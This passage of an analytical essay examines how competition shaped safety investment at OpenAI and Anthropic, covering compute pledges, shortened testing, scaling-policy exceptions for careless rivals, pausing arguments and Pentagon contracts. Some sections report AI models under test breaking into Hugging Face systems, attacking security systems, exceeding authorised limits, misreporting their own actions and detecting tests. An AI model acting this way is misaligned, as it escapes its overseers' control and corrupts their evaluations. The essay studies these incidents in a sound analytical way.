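A new experiment could assign starting positions at random, so that a preference for Unsafe play could not explain who was ahead. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied players' starting positions in a laboratory patent race. If a one-step lead at the start mattered as much as it did after mutual Safe play, with 43 percent of leaders and 57 percent of laggards choosing Unsafe in the first round, about 360 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the true effect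 were half as large, the experiment would need about 1,400. It would be wiser to plan for the larger number, since the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10 when studies were replicated in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

Some participants should race alone, with the same prize and risk, to measure the effect of having a rival. Others should play in teams, or in a version where one player's setback eliminates everyone's earnings.

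Sponsorship would be fairly easy to add to these experiments. Experimenters could give some players a sponsor who pays a bonus for finishing first and others a sponsor who pays only for a product that passes a test. They could also hide the players' positions to imitate secrecy, or tell players that their rival represents a hostile country. Because the experimenters would assign the sponsors, careful players could not choose careful sponsors, as careful labs can in the real world.

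The Future of Life Institute funded the project behind the human experiment, Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which also set out to test penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. Role-playing exercises can include more of the politics, but researchers have less control over them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the future of AI, by questioning three of its senior facilitators. Their impressions could suggest which kinds of sponsor and rival to test, but researchers can't use them to measure how much either changes a player's choices.

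## OpenAI's spending of compute, staff and testing time on safety

Researchers can randomly assign rivals to players in an experiment, but not to a real lab. The next best method is to follow one lab for several years as its competition grows. OpenAI suits this because it made unusually specific promises about safety and many of its safety staff have quit and talked about it.

### The promise to stand aside

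In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared AGI development becoming a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

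In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a trailing team that could bind itself to stop competing and help the leader would remove the danger, because a leader with no one behind it takes every precaution. But the leader has to believe the promise, and the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to deserve help. The charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so it would have to compete hard until it stopped.

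OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, leave out the promise (Euronews, 2026). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that no one holds the ring. His view gives some reason to drop the promise, because if several labs share the lead, there is no single project to stand aside for. Still, OpenAI no longer promises to yield to a careful rival, and since 2025 its safety framework has let it relax its own requirements if a careless one releases a dangerous model.

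*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. Wording changes like these are weak evidence about safety investment because the words cost nothing to include. OpenAI's promise of computing power is a better test because chips are expensive.

### What the 20 percent pledge meant

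In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, hoped to solve the problem in four years. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the same period. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

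OpenAI pledged less than it seemed to. The pledge covered only compute "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips that OpenAI bought later did not count. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, since it expected "many teams to contribute". The pledge set no schedule, and one source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last.

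Suppose that OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total then doubled every year, giving 1,500 units over four years. These are made-up numbers, but they show how far apart the readings are:

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
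| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has in each year | 20 | 300 | 20% |

Newspaper readers could easily have come away with the last reading, although it is not what OpenAI wrote. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the pledge as 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Under the same assumptions, the narrowest honest reading amounts to a fifteenth as much computing power.

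### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Sutskever left in the middle of the month and Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was moving them elsewhere in the company. At least six other safety researchers had left in the preceding months.

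Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" computing power between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

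On the most generous reading, OpenAI hadn't broken its pledge, because four years from July 2023 ends in July 2027 and other teams could in principle still use up the promised amount. This is a fairly serious flaw in the pledge, since no one could have shown in 2024 that OpenAI had broken it, whatever the company did. The rejected requests are better evidence than the missing 20 percent. They concern spare capacity, so they come close to showing what share of additional computing power went to safety, and for this team that share was apparently near zero.

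The sources had reason to be bitter, since they had been close to a team that lost a fight over budgets. But they also feared that speaking out could lose them their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Five of the sources backed Leike's public account, which makes it hard to dismiss, though Kahn's article gives no figures for what the team received.

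### Testing time in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in the same week that Sutskever left. Employees later told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. One said managers had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

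The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently received just days to test OpenAI's new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester from the same report as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

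Two of the complaints were about the kind of testing rather than its length. Former staff objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training is finished, and then released a slightly different version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, questioned whether the company was still fine-tuning its newest models for tests. Such fine-tuning means giving a model extra training on, say, biology to find out how much a determined misuser could get from it. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a model from early 2025, mentions such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models.

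OpenAI answered that it had automated much of its testing and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. On fine-tuning, it said that no standard required a particular method and that it followed best practice. Outsource Accelerator quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

### Whether shorter testing means less safety

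Automation could shorten testing without making it worse. A program can ask a model thousands of dangerous questions and grade the answers overnight. A new model that differs little from the last may also need fewer new tests than GPT-4 did.

Cutting testing from six months to one week without dropping any of it would require doing the work about 26 times faster, and automation only speeds up the work that can be automated. If a fifth of the original 26 weeks went to work like expert interviews with the model or trials with human volunteers, that work alone would still take more than five weeks. For everything to fit into one week, such work could have taken up no more than about 4 percent of the original time. OpenAI could hire more testers and run them in parallel, but the eight people in the Financial Times report described fewer resources as well as less time. So it seems likely that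 OpenAI dropped some testing rather than speeding it all up.

There is now a dated example to compare with these accounts. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological disasters, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives this timetable:

| Date | Event | Days since access began |
|---|---|---|
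| October 26 | OpenAI gives SecureBio access | 0 |
| October 30 | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 4 |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for launch | 11 |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

OpenAI protects its models in two layers, by training them to refuse and by running separate filters over the conversation. The tests found that an early version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when the filters were off. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused all of them. With the full set of protections on, the model had refused throughout the tests, so users would probably not have noticed the gap, but it meant one of the two layers was hardly working.

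The fix depended on having another two weeks to make it and test again, so I would not conclude from this that four days is enough.

The 22 days of testing were longer than the "days" testers had in 2025 and far shorter than the six months for GPT-4, but one tester's schedule doesn't show how long the others had. SecureBio also examined the versions intended for launch, which partly addresses the earlier complaint that testers were given checkpoints instead of final models.

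More testing is not always safer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Running the tests for another month in the same poorly sealed environment would have given the models more time to get out.

### Pauses, a cancelled launch and a resignation

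OpenAI slowed down several times after the break-in. In August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger protections against harmful hacking.

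Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, so OpenAI lost between 17 and 47 days, depending on the planned October date. This is comparable to the 18-day delay in Gan's example.

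David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned days after the cancellation. He wrote in The Atlantic that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*).

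Robinson criticized OpenAI under his own name and was unusually well placed to see how it prepared its launches. But the published extracts from his essay describe the company's culture and pace without giving hours or budgets that anyone could check. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In November, its leaders extended that last idea to the whole industry by proposing common limits.

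OpenAI's newest system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe a lot of testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives people and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. It includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and whether the model could help improve AI.

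OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work. Citing the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. This weakens the case for fast automated testing, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in actual work.

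A long system card is evidence of broad testing, but it can't replace figures for staff and computing power. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute no headcount for its safety teams, so outsiders can't compare today's safety staff with the 25 or so people in 2024.

### Which explanation fits

The best-supported explanation for the rush to release GPT-4o is that OpenAI wanted to launch before Google. OpenAI released the model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, compressing months of planned safety tests into a week. This is one side's claim, but it fits the dates and the employees' complaints. The evidence for 2025 is weaker. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was racing to stay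 ahead of, but it doesn't connect any specific shortened test to a specific launch.

Internal disagreement explains the missing computing power better. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse afterwards, because it had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for them. Another said the trouble had existed from the start, in which case the quarrel can't fully explain it. There was also a disagreement about the work itself. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach that put more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones. A manager who favored that approach could have refused the team's requests without considering safety less important.

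Investor pressure is plausible but harder to detect. In an essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI said it capped shareholders' returns to reduce its incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous, in effect admitting that investors could push it to do so. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026 while Anthropic insisted that it had no need to, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investor pressure alone therefore can't explain why the two companies decided differently.

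Automation explains some of the fall in testing time, but not why o3-mini's safety report gave no results for fine-tuned versions of newer models.

Each of these pressures has worked in more than one direction. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that OpenAI postponed an open model in July 2025 for more safety tests, and that Altman stressed the company could never take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after releasing them. The pauses of 2026 came after the Hugging Face break-in, which had already prompted a bill in Congress to require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. OpenAI seems to have slowed down most readily when a failure would be irreversible or when people would plainly blame the company for it. This is roughly what the externality argument predicts, since more of the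 harm falls on the developer in these cases.

Military sponsorship can't explain the early shortfalls. By the time OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025, the Superalignment team had been gone for a year and the Financial Times had published its report on testing.

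## Promises to pause, and exceptions when rivals do not

Nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its computing pledge, because the pledge set no schedule. A frontier safety framework, the kind of company policy that the scorecards grade, should be harder to evade. The company names a capability threshold, such as being able to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and tests whether its models have reached it. If one has, the company must have a particular safeguard in place, such as security good enough to keep criminal hackers from stealing the model. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company stops training or delays the release until it is.

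The last step, a halt, causes the longest delay, so competition threatens it most directly. Anthropic promised such a halt in 2023 and withdrew the promise in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept frameworks with exceptions that depend on what other developers do.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1 and Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

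Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have been a safety investment even if it never paused.

Under its testing schedule, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips) grew fourfold. It aimed to set a warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still have a 1.5-fold safety margin. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a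 model had already crossed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

This precision lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it could not estimate it with any confidence, and it lengthened the interval between regular tests from three months to six. Anthropic's log of changes (2026) admits that the company finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Because Anthropic reported even a three-day lapse, it was probably taking its rules seriously. By Anthropic's account, these early changes came from the difficulty of testing and had nothing to do with rivals.

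Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2023 policy that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous, since that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

By May 2025 a different footnote had largely reversed this. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The main text still included the promise to pause, but the exception for rivals was in place nine months before the rewrite that made the news.

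### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. The main differences from the original are these:

| Question | 2023 policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Can rivals' carelessness justify going ahead? | No, except in an extreme emergency | Yes, but if this plays a major role, the board and an outside trust must approve |
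| What must future safeguards achieve? | Controls that Anthropic defines before it reaches each level | A "strong argument" that risk is contained, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
| What does Anthropic publish? | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high either, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that stronger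 models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible".

These difficulties are real, but they don't justify dropping the promise unless others would carry on during the pause and do harm. The 2023 policy promised a pause precisely for cases where nobody could yet build a safeguard. Ambiguous tests are a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Anthropic was fairly open about the role of competition, telling Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

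The old policy seems to have raised safety investment while it lasted. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company brought level 3 safeguards into force in May 2025. Anthropic expected the security part of that standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, one of the few staffing figures developers have published. It describes the burden as reasonable. Anthropic mentions no pause in its account of what the policy achieved, so the promise may never have delayed its work.

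The new safety goals are public but not binding. By April 2 Anthropic had met two of them, launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can check goals like these more easily than they could check OpenAI's computing pledge, but Anthropic picks the goals and can change them. The risk reports are more promising. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and must admit when it regards the danger as significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outside experts must review any report that covers a sufficiently powerful model and omits information a safety researcher would need.

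### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets out what the company will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
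- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is the dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model, only a leader with a big enough lead takes every precaution, and the appendix matches that result almost exactly. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and an April revision made clear that it remains free to do so, as a company without any policy would be.

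The duties to delay also apply only to highly capable models, a category Anthropic has repeatedly redefined. Since July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the overall pace of AI progress. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would be unchanged and the model would not meet the second test. Anthropic says the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate. This is defensible, but it means that AI could take over much of the research without triggering any duty to delay.

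### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's exceptions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. As written, this is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy.

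The framework makes an exception: if another developer builds or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was blunter: "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics seized on that line.

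*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a more basic objection, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" even without the exception, because OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks but never states how sure it has to be. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, and the internal safety group can advise but not block it. Anthropic's exception is harder to get approved, since its board and an outside trust must approve a risk report that leans heavily on comparisons with rivals. However, OpenAI's exception adds the condition that OpenAI stay above the standard of the developer that lapsed.

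Google DeepMind's condition is looser than both. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition could apply if other developers decline to do so, even if none of them releases a dangerous model.

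OpenAI's exception can only loosen its requirements, whereas two of Anthropic's three clauses can tighten Anthropic's requirements when a competitor does well. Companies may be more likely to keep a promise to be as careful as their rivals than a promise to be careful whatever their rivals do, because under the first kind of promise each company gains something from its own restraint. This works only if rivals can see each other's precautions, and companies publish little about them.

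### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues for dropping the promise on the grounds that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers together. If one paused and the others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also fall behind the frontier, losing its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence the industry and governments. Its pause could therefore make the world more dangerous.

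An example with made-up numbers shows when this works. Suppose that, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that a careful lab has a 60 percent chance of winning, and that its AI would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. A pause would cut that risk to 1 percent but make the rival more likely to win.

| Rival's risk if it wins | Rival's chance of winning without and with the pause | Total risk without the pause | Total risk with the pause |
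|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40%, then 70% | 11% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 40%, then 45% | 11% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 40%, then 70% | 5% | 3.8% |

The pause backfires in the first row, where the rival is much more careless and the pausing lab loses a lot of ground. If either condition is false, the pause helps. The argument against pausing alone therefore depends on the particular rival and the particular delay, and it can't settle in advance whether a lab should ever do so. It is also convenient for labs, because almost any lab can believe that its competitors are the careless ones.

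Anthropic's premise also weakens the argument somewhat. If several developers could each cause a catastrophe, not just the winner, then a lab that pauses removes its own share of the danger whoever is ahead. Pausing would do harm only indirectly, through lost safety research and influence. These losses are plausible, but a company with a large safety staff could keep studying its existing models. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

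The opposite worry is that if every lab has an exception for careless rivals, one careless lab can release all the others from their promises. Anthropic's second clause requires strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If there are five, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of taking proper precautions, the chance that all five do is 33 percent. A single failure would end the duty, and so might a company that merely kept its precautions secret.

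The exceptions only partly free companies from their promises, because they still require minimum safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and a rival launched a dangerous model with safeguards at 40, OpenAI could lower its own from 80 to 41, but not to zero. Anthropic says it will maintain its level 3 protections whatever others do. A single lapse by a rival should therefore lower standards once rather than lead to repeated reductions.

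Each lab judges its own contribution separately, which is the harder problem. Suppose a careless developer creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and three others each add a separate risk of 1 percent by relaxing their safeguards. Each of the three can fairly say that it has hardly changed the total, but together they have raised it to nearly 13 percent. This is the externality again, and OpenAI's test of whether a change would "meaningfully increase" the overall risk doesn't account for it unless OpenAI also counts what the other labs will do next.

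### Delays in 2026

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws really had jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

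The episode suggests that the company may still be willing to accept a delay. However, it delayed a release and did not pause training. A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it to build the next one, so it loses sales without necessarily falling behind its rivals.

OpenAI went further with its slowdown of Astra in August. It had already stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. The dates were:

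| Date | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability, and pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Discloses the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run |
| August 28 | Restarts the large run |
| September 1 | Classes Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Releases the model |

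Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, called the pause the first time a lab had publicly slowed a model's development specifically over cybersecurity.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause that exempted work already meeting the new rules, although a reader of its framework might expect a full halt. Whether this broke the framework's rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18 it still described a revision as future work.

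OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring introduced with the slowdown takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. (This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent pledge of 2023.) In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some of that improvement came from longer-running research rather than from the slowdown.

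Since Anthropic insisted at the time that it had no need to pause, OpenAI's decision is the closest test so far of the argument about pausing alone. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, and there is no sign that a less careful developer took over the field in the meantime. A few weeks is a weak test, because Anthropic is worried about safeguards that might take years to build. But it shows that a lab can stop part of its training on its own and remain competitive.

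### Critics outside and inside the companies

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reported this view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, so it broke no rule of its own. But a promise to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing becomes difficult, and Anthropic removed this one before it reached the levels where it expected the difficulty to become prohibitive.

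Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, described the resignation in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), along with a response from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Both accept that the danger is serious, but they disagree about whether a company that believes this should keep building.

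On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

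The signatories are too varied to have all wanted the same remedy, and their signatures don't measure how much a company spends on safety. Anthropic's first place among nine companies in the AI Safety Index doesn't contradict the statement, since the most careful company can still be unsafe. Anthropic's published answer to the charge about the pause is its February argument against stopping alone.

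Six days later, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

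Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also separated the risks of possessing a powerful model, such as theft or escape, from the risks of selling one, and promised to stop training if it couldn't contain the risks of possession. Under the present policy, Anthropic would not have to stop training in that situation if a careless rival were close behind.

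## The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers and its dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove two rules about what the US military may do with its models, in the same week that it abandoned its promise to pause. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and Anthropic sued. The court papers and the contracts that journalists obtained in September are probably the most detailed public evidence of how a military customer treats AGI projects.

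### Company rules on military use

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models but kept a ban on using them to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* presents both changes as signs of how far the industry has strayed from its early commitments to safety.

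Both changes concerned use restrictions, and neither required the company to test its models less. OpenAI changed its policy well over a year before it won a Pentagon contract, so it may have been preparing to take on military customers rather than meeting the demands of one. Google explained its decision partly by competition between countries, writing that there was a global contest for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI development.

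Anthropic loosened its rules too. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. The policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout.

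### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements ran for two years, so each was worth at most $100 million a year on average. That was roughly 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, which was running at about $10 billion that summer, and 2 percent of Anthropic's, which was running at about $5 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million would have been less than 0.1 percent of a year's revenue. xAI reportedly expected revenue of about $500 million in 2025, so a two-year award of the same size could have supplied a fifth of its revenue.

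The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting.

The four companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. They would provide their best models, explain what future models might do and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and datasets for measuring how well a model handles military tasks. Their engineers and policy experts would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are role-played rehearsals of a crisis. This is joint development more than a purchase, although Anthropic's critics and defenders have mostly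 treated it as a purchase.

The datasets might improve safety, because a lab unfamiliar with military work can't easily test how its models fail at it. They could equally help the lab make its models more capable.

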